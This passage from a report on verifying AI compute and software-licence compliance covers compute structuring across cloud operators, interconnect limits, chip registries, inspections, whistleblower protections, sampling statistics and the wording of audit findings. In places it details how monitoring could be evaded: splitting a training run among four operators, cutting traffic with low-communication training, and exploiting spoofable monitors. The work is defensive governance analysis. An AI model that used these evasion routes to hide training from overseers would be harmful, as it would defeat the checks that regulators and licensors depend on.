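| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Whether the chips did more work than declared; reruns have to supply the rest | Nothing where there is no sensor |
| Whistleblower programmes | Possibly the program's name and who ran it | Possibly the location and owner |
| Interviews with staff | The same, if someone reveals it | The same, if someone reveals it |
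| National intelligence | Possibly code or messages about it | Signs of construction, purchases or use |

Baker and colleagues fill the gap shown for taps and sensors in the right-hand column by tracking chips from the factory onwards, or by putting servers in tamper-proof enclosures that block forbidden work. Tracking, like Nvidia's location checks, shows where a chip is but not which program it runs.

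The technical layers are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues think people could probably get around them until much more research is done. If the security features in existing chips proved too weak, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The layers that depend on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. They work best when many people know about a project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. By contrast, a tenant with 800 chips might have a dozen engineers, perhaps only two of whom would know where a program came from.

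### One job divided among several operators

People sometimes split a large payment into small ones so that no bank has to report it, which is known as structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, apply the idea to training. They consider jobs whose parts run one after another, jobs whose parts run at the same time and exchange updates, and training that someone has disguised as other work. Their method relies on five assumptions:

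- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs.
- Operators can record each job's size, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code.
- Operators verify who their customers are.
- Operators report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The last assumption gives the method a realistic target, which is to delay secret training rather than make it impossible. Seferis and Fist count the method as a success if it forces an evader to take three years or more, by which time other developers should have moved ahead.

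In the first of the method's two stages, each operator labels its jobs. It labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as such, or if the job's total operations, speed and bandwidth between servers all exceed set thresholds. If only one or two of these exceed their thresholds, it labels the job "potentially training". The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal limit because the parts of a divided job may be small. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for a legal limit of 10^26.

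In the second stage, someone adds up each customer's suspect jobs, including jobs that ran one after another and simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. The customer is due for inspection if

total operations ≥ C, or total operations ÷ total time ≥ R

where C is the legal limit and R is a speed low enough that reaching the limit would take three or four years.

Seferis and Fist ran no experiments, so their conclusions rest on reasoning. They argue that splitting a job into consecutive parts doesn't help if somebody adds the parts together. Simultaneous parts normally have to exchange so much data that operators would notice, even if a newer training method reduced the amount 1,000-fold. A disguise can add activity to a job, but can't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. This last argument is sound for the number of operations but weaker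 for bandwidth, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less of it.

#### Why the records have to meet

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 18 months. At the theoretical peak for eight-bit numbers, that takes about 1,070 H100s. The developer rents a quarter of them from each of four operators. Each operator handles about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the legal limit, and its chips together run at about half the speed that would trigger an inspection if R is set for three years. None of the four operators would raise an alarm based on its own figures.

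The total passes both limits if all four operators correctly label and report their part, but if only one does, it stays below both and no inspection follows. The workload also goes uninspected if the operators keep accurate records but never compare them. Because the method adds up jobs by customer, it also misses the workload if the four contracts are with companies whose common owner nobody has identified.

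The assumption about fewer than ten companies is weak here because it covers only operators large enough for a whole frontier training run, and a divided job can use smaller ones. Many more companies can rent out 270 H100s, and they are in countries with different laws. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that operators only partially share such records today, and that the main obstacle is political.

Broad labels make an operator less likely to miss part of a split workload, but they also produce many false alarms. At peak speed, 64 H100s pass 10^24 operations in about three months, whatever they are doing. A company that used 1,070 H100s only to answer customers' questions would also be due for inspection after 18 months. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect few customers to be involved. Their expectation seems right for the largest developers but optimistic for customers with several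 hundred chips.

The method would fail if a developer could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because the simultaneous jobs would exchange too little data for anyone to connect them. Researchers have reported doing this with small models, but nobody has shown it at the scale of the largest ones.

An alarm gives the auditor a customer, a size and some dates, but no program name. Comparing customer records would be more useful to the software company than the alarm, because it could reveal the tenant's account in Indonesia. An auditor could then ask to search the 25 servers there too.

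### Limits on connections between groups of chips

The parties could also try to make divided training impractical by capping how much data can pass between groups of chips. This interconnect limit would hamper training much more than serving, because groups that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to all its weights.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates the data rates that Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, would need on groups of 128 H100s. Training would need about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, roughly 1.5 million times the 85 or so kilobytes a second needed to serve text. Inspectors could check the cables and switches on site without seeing the tenant's code.

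MIRI has since published a small test on real chips. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, and measured the traffic between them.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes a second on average |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second, with almost nothing in between |
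| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

Researchers proposed a data transfer limit of one megabyte a second, which separated training from serving in all their tests. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for loading. Without one, loading Llama 3.1 under the stricter limit in the earlier MIRI report would take about 75 days.

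#### Training that communicates less

DiLoCo is a published method in which each group trains alone for many steps before the groups average their results. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the groups average every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining bursts were still far above the limit, and the monitor flagged them.

Researchers can combine such methods with data compression, which makes that result less reassuring. The earlier MIRI report assumes that Llama's groups exchange results 100 times less often and send 100 times less data each time. Training would then need about 13 megabytes a second, roughly 150 times what serving needs instead of 1.5 million times. The estimate is rough because the evidence for that much compression comes from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and the tests of infrequent exchange used much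 smaller models.

On those assumptions, the report's suggested limit of 125 kilobytes a second would make training about 105 times slower. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of one megabyte a second would make it only about 13 times slower, so a 100-day run would take 3.6 years. That would just meet Seferis and Fist's standard of three years, but a further small reduction in communication would bring the run below it.

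A stricter limit would restrict lawful work. Image generation in the MIRI test would exceed 125 kilobytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving the large DeepSeek-R1 model could need about 1.4 megabytes a second, which is already above their proposed limit. Operators of busy services would therefore push to loosen the limit at the same time as better training methods made it necessary to tighten it.

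The test was also very small, with only four chips. The monitor was software on the tested party's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable", so a real system would need secure hardware. They didn't test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Much of the computing goes into generating those attempts, so an interconnect limit might hardly slow it. They still consider interconnect limits promising, which is reasonable for preventing the largest conventional training runs.

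The limit can't show which program is running, and it doesn't prevent training within a group. At peak speed, a group of 128 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations in a year without sending any data outside the group. That is far below 10^26 operations, but more than enough to breach a licence.

### Counting chips and checking suppliers

Looking for secret data centres is an unreliable way to complete the list of machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 5,000 H100s need about six megawatts, while roughly 500 data centres worldwide have more than ten megawatts available. Most data-centre power doesn't go to AI. At the same rate, 800 H100s would need only about one megawatt, which would be hard to notice on a satellite image or an electricity bill.

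*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips. Owners would register every AI chip and its location, and update the register when they sold one. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, check the identifiers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to show whether anyone removed chips between visits. As with reruns, checking 300 chips at random would give a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of the registered chips were missing.

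Counting the chips at a declared site can reveal that an undeclared site exists, because a chip missing from its registered location is presumably somewhere else. But this works only for registered chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so registering new ones is fairly practical, but millions of older ones are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If 1% of the lower figure went unregistered, that would be 15,000 chips, almost 19 times as many as the Malaysian tenant rents.

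Supplier records help to find such gaps. If Nvidia's records showed 1,000 chips delivered to the Malaysian operator and the auditor counted 800, the operator would have to explain the other 200, which might belong to another customer. Customs records can help to find gaps across a whole country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for AI chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and comparing them with financial records of large purchases.

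All of this evidence is about hardware. An invoice for chips doesn't show what software anyone installed on them, but a rental invoice can show the auditor which operator to ask next.

Different kinds of concealment defeat different checks. A data centre disguised as another kind of building may go unnoticed in satellite images, but Baker and colleagues point out that unusual construction tends to involve more contractors, any of whom might talk. Spreading chips among small sites makes them harder to find by power use or site size, but tracking chips from the factory still works. Hidden ownership makes customer records misleading but doesn't change a physical count of the chips. Chips made and used in the same country don't appear in customs records, so inspectors would need access to the factory.

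### Challenge inspections

When records suggest that a site is missing from the list, someone has to inspect it. Article X of MIRI's draft treaty, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, would let a member state request an inspection of any suspected site on another member's territory. A majority of the treaty's executive council would have to approve the inspection. The host country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

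These rules are better suited to finding chips than software. Watching the exits makes it hard to remove 100 servers but doesn't stop anyone inside from deleting a program. Once inside, the inspectors could search the disks for traces of deletion, if the treaty and the host country gave them access. Even without that access, they could count the machines and compare their identifiers with the register.

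The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which is enough to follow up good leads but far too few to search a country with hundreds of data centres. Both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. To avoid delays, the treaty organisation would keep lists of people approved in advance.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can sometimes provide leads that instruments would miss. The draft treaty protects people who report concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training or false declarations. It bans retaliation, cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent a report, and requires member states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends interviewing staff in neutral places. Baker and colleagues propose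 regular in-person meetings, which make it harder for an employer or government to block reports.

Paying whistleblowers may also help. Wasil and colleagues describe the US programme for reporting securities violations, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

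A witness's role determines what they can reveal. A technician who installs servers may know of an unlisted room but not which programs run there. An engineer might say, "We trained with version 4.3 in Indonesia", which identifies the program, the run and the place. Either could be mistaken or have a grudge against the employer, so the auditor would still need a file, a job record or an invoice that supports the account.

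The software company has no treaty to rely on, but it can test whether the list of 100 servers is complete. It can ask the tenant for invoices and a signed list of all the computing power the tenant has rented since 1 March. The auditor can check the tenant's shared storage for checkpoints written when no local job was running, since another machine may have produced them. If version 4.3 contacts a licence server when it starts, the company's own logs may already contain the address of the machines in Indonesia.

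## Working out what a clean result is worth

Suppose the auditor has tested the machine list, searched the machines and found no copy of the restricted program. This result is more reassuring the more likely the search was to find a copy if there was one. The auditor can calculate that chance only for listed machines and for versions in the reference list.

### How many machines to inspect

In the Malaysian case the auditor can search every disk on 100 servers. At a large cloud company, the auditor may have time only for a sample. If N machines are on the list, D of them hold the software, and the auditor picks n at random, the chance of missing every copy is approximately:

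P(miss) ≈ (1 − s × n/N)^D

The detection rate s is the chance that searching a machine that holds the software will reveal it. Each of the D machines that hold the software has an n/N chance of being sampled and, if sampled, a chance s of producing a match. The auditor finds nothing only if none of the D machines produces a match.

If 50 of 10,000 machines hold the software, auditors need about 580 inspections for a 95% chance of finding it at least once when s is 1, and about 830 when s is 0.7. The number of inspections needed rises steeply when fewer machines hold the software.

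| Machines holding the software, out of 10,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance, s = 1 | Inspections for a 95% chance, s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 85 |
| 50 | 580 | 830 |
| 10 | 2,590 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 4,510 | 6,440 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Out of reach |

In the last row, even a search of all 10,000 machines would find the single copy only 70% of the time. If a licence forbids holding even one copy, a small sample can't show that the tenant complied.

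Nuclear inspectors also use an approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, compares the International Atomic Energy Agency's sample-size formula with the exact one. The error is often small. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes spot checks on AI training and inference. In its example, 100 of 1,000 blocks of work are false, and a client checks 1% of the blocks. The paper gives the chance of detection as about 65%, and the formula above gives 63%.

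The formula is inaccurate when a large share of the machines hold the software. Suppose a training run is live on 64 of the tenant's 100 servers and the auditor copies the memory of three. If the search never misses, the formula gives an 86% chance of catching the run, but the true figure is about 96%. In such cases, (1 − s × D/N)^n is a better approximation of the chance of missing it.

The auditor can estimate s from the test with planted copies. If the tool finds 14 of 20, the best estimate is 70%, but a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88% would fit that result. At 46%, the auditor would need more than 1,200 inspections instead of 830.

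### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the auditor picks machines one by one. Suppose the 10,000 machines are in 200 racks of 50, and the auditor saves time by searching 12 whole racks, or 600 machines. If the 50 copies are scattered, that is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If all 50 are in one rack, the chance is 12 in 200, or 6%. Plant-health inspectors have the same problem with pests that gather in one part of a shipment. *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization, has a separate method for such pests.

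The formula also assumes that the software stays where it is. If the search takes two weeks, a tenant who can see which servers the auditor has finished can move a copy to one of them. The auditor can prevent this by taking snapshots of all the disks at once and choosing the sample afterwards. Where that isn't possible, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice, random timing and letting inspectors name the chips they want by identifier.

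*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips log traces of the models they train and that inspectors examine a random sample. With 10 million chips in the world, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching any training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Spreading a run over more time and fewer chips would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the chips would go through more rounds of inspection, an advantage that an auditor who visits only once doesn't have.

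The formula doesn't apply if the operator chooses the machines, and even an honest random draw needs checking. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to verify training runs by recomputing randomly chosen segments. In one test, a tenth of the segments were fabricated and the verifier drew ten each time. It should have missed all the fabricated segments in 30% of runs, but it missed them in 21 of 45, or 47%. If the runs were independent, a result that bad would happen by chance only a little more than 1% of the time. It may still have been chance, but an auditor who saw this in a rehearsal should check how the tool picks its random numbers.

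If a version is not on the reference list, s is zero and the chance of missing it is (1 − 0)^D, which is 1 however many machines the auditor inspects. More inspections may also fail to help when s is moderate. A tool that finds 70% of altered copies may have a 70% chance of finding each one, or it may always find some kinds of alteration and never find others. If the tenant put the same altered copy on all 50 machines, the second kind of tool would detect the alteration on every machine inspected or on none, and more inspections couldn't raise the chance of detecting it above 70%.

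#### Assuming the worst case

The IAEA deals with some of this by assuming that a cheat chooses whatever is hardest to detect. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains that someone diverting nuclear material can take a lot from a few containers, which inspectors may not pick, or a little from many, in amounts their instruments may not detect. The agency calculates the chance of detection across this range of strategies and reports the lowest.

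Bevill and colleagues then consider a cheat who divides the theft among groups of containers. In an example with invented but realistic figures, inspectors measured 137 of 1,800 uranium cylinders in three groups. The chance of detection was lowest, at 11.2%, when about a fifth of the diverted amount came from depleted uranium and the rest from enriched. An auditor who samples training servers, build servers and backups separately should do the same calculation across all three and report the lowest chance of detection.

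#### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Suppose the software company thought there was a 30% chance that 50 of the 10,000 machines held its program. If auditors inspected 580 machines, which gave them a 95% chance of finding at least one copy, and found none, the company should lower its estimate to about 2%. But if it had thought there was a 30% chance of a copy on just one machine, the search would have had only about a 6% chance of finding it, and the company should still put the chance at about 29%.

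### Why most flags can be wrong

A method can also flag an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose those rates hold for whole runs, and an operator applies the classifier to 10,000 runs, of which 100 are training. It would correctly flag about 99 of the training runs and wrongly flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the 402 flags would be right.

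| Training runs among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's flags were correct. But most of their test runs were training, a far higher share than a regulator would expect on machines where training is forbidden.

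The low base rate also means that almost all the runs the classifier doesn't flag are innocent. Only about one of those 9,598 or so runs is training, but a broken classifier that never flagged anything would also be right about 99% of the 10,000 runs. Suppose all 100 training runs used the disguise that was hardest to detect, which the classifier caught 43% of the time when that disguise was new to it. The classifier would miss 57 of the 100 training runs, yet more than 99% of the unflagged runs would still be innocent. The auditor should therefore report the detection rate, not the share of clean results that are correct.

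A published false-positive rate may not hold at another site. If the rate were 6% at a data centre full of busy model services, only one flag in seven would be correct. The auditor can check the rate by running the classifier on jobs known to be innocent. If it flags none of 300 such jobs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate for that kind of job is below 1%, but a test on 20 quiet jobs would prove very little.

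Even a correct flag only identifies a job for the software company to investigate, because the tenant in Malaysia lawfully trains models all the time.

### When a second method helps

Suppose the auditor checks all 402 flags with a second method that detects 90% of training runs and wrongly flags 5% of other work. If the two methods' errors are independent, about 89 correct flags and 15 false ones remain, so about 85% of the remaining flags are correct. However, 11 of the 100 training runs now go undetected because the auditor requires both methods to agree.

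Running the same classifier again wouldn't have this effect, because if it misclassifies a physics simulation as training today, it will probably do so again tomorrow.

The same applies to clean results. If two searches each have a 30% chance of missing the program, and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss it is 9%. Now suppose both rely on the operator's machine list, and there is a 20% chance that the program is only on machines missing from that list. The chance that both miss it rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09, or about 27%. More searches of the same list could not bring it below 20%.

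| Pair of methods | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Hash search and bills of materials | A version missing from the reference list |
| k8s-aibom and the tenant's job logs | A tenant who edits both, since the tenant administers both systems |
| Job logs and the operator's power readings | A machine missing from the operator's list |
| File search and the software company's licence-server log | A copy that is missing from the reference list and never contacts the licence server |

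The last pair is probably the best available in the Malaysian case, because the log can include machines that nobody declared. But the software company keeps that log and has an interest in the result, so the auditor should ask for the original records rather than a summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, calls for its most demanding audits to use several teams with no shared dependencies. Two teams that use the same list, tool and login would not meet that condition.

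### Following up a flag

At five hours each, 402 flags would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The auditor could start with the largest jobs, or with those where a mistake would matter most. For each flag, a fair procedure has five steps:

1. **Preserve the record.** The auditor saves the raw readings or files, the tool's version and settings, and any logs that will soon expire.
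2. **Repeat the test.** A second person runs it again on the saved data, which exposes slips such as a wrong date or server number.
3. **Seek a different kind of evidence.** For a telemetry flag, this could be the script that the job started. For a file match, it could be proof that the matching files aren't open source.
4. **Hear the operator.** The operator, and the tenant if it is a separate company, see the draft finding and can correct errors or add context.
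5. **Escalate.** If they still disagree, a neutral expert or arbitrator decides by a fixed date.

Accountants' general standard for this kind of work is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. If a warning sign appears in a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner must keep investigating until they can either conclude that the problem is unlikely or confirm it. They must weigh evidence that contradicts their conclusion as well as evidence that supports it. Their file must let an experienced outsider understand what they did and why, and it must show who made any later change, when and why.

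*Frontier AI Auditing* says the final record should include the company's objections, where appropriate, and how the auditor dealt with them. It also recommends limiting the company's chances to respond, so that a right to correct errors doesn't become a way to negotiate the result.

The sources disagree about how to treat a party that refuses access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should draw an adverse inference if the refusal isn't adequately justified, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* would treat a refusal as an indication of guilt. Under the IAASB's standard, an auditor who lacks evidence issues a qualified conclusion, issues no conclusion, or withdraws from the engagement. The IAASB's approach is safer for a finding of fact, because a tenant may refuse access to protect its clients' data. The contract can still penalize the refusal itself.

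### Levels of assurance

The IAASB's standard distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a problem. They must warn readers in the report that this assurance is substantially lower. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, Australian guidance on such engagements, advises that readers generally need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would do them more harm.

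One report can give reasonable assurance on some matters and limited assurance on others, as a model report in IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) does. This suits a software audit, where a hash match can be close to certain but a clean search of the same disks is much less so.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels, which are more specific about deception:

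| Level | Typical length | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Evasion methods that the designers had never thought of |

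It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 it considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. The visit to Malaysia would count as level 1 based on its length, although the auditor examines the disks directly instead of relying on what the tenant says.

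### Wording the findings

Each finding should state what the auditor established, on which machines and dates, and from what evidence. The examples below use invented details from the Malaysian case. Which one applies depends on what the auditor found.

**Present**

> "On 15 September 2026, the tenant's registry held version 4.3 of the program in 32 container images. All 140 of the company's unpublished files for that version match by SHA-256 hash. We have not determined whether anyone ran the program or whether a licence covered this copy."

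**Run**

> "In our opinion, someone ran version 4.3 on 512 of the tenant's chips from 3 to 12 July 2026. The job's script calls the program, the checkpoints from those dates are in its format, and the operator's power readings fit a job of that size. We give no opinion on whether a licence covered the run."

Both examples are positive statements, which need reasonable assurance. If the script were the only evidence, the auditor should say only that the records are consistent with a run.

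**Not found within stated limits**

> "From 15 to 19 September 2026, we searched the disks of all 100 servers on the operator's list for versions 4.0 to 4.6. Nothing we found causes us to believe that the disks held any of these versions. In a test, our tool found 14 of 20 altered copies. We did not search any other machines that the tenant may use."

The nuclear inspectors also word their conclusions to match their access. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded for 75 states that "all nuclear material" had remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, which had also accepted its wider inspection powers, it could conclude this only for declared material. An auditor who has searched only declared servers should likewise limit the conclusion to those servers.

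**Inconclusive**

> "We could not determine whether anyone ran the program between 1 March and 16 June 2026. The tenant's scheduler keeps logs for 90 days, and the operator has no backup of the earlier logs. We therefore give no conclusion for those 108 days."

The IAASB calls this a scope limitation. If it affects only part of the period, the auditor can give a qualified conclusion for the whole period, using the words "except for". If the missing part could change the answer to the whole question, the auditor should give no conclusion. An auditor who has found a violation elsewhere must describe both the violation and the gap, so that neither hides the other.

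The IAEA's reports on Iran show how specific such a finding can be. The IAEA (2025) stated that since 13 June 2025 it had received no accounting reports and had entered no safeguarded site in Iran except the Bushehr power plant. In a later report, described in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, the agency warned of a "loss of continuity of knowledge". After a gap like that, inspectors can't assume that what they last saw is still there.

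In a June 2025 statement, the IAEA also said what would change its position. It could give no assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve the outstanding issues. The auditor in Malaysia could include a similar statement, offering to reopen the question if anyone produces a copy of the job logs from before 17 June.
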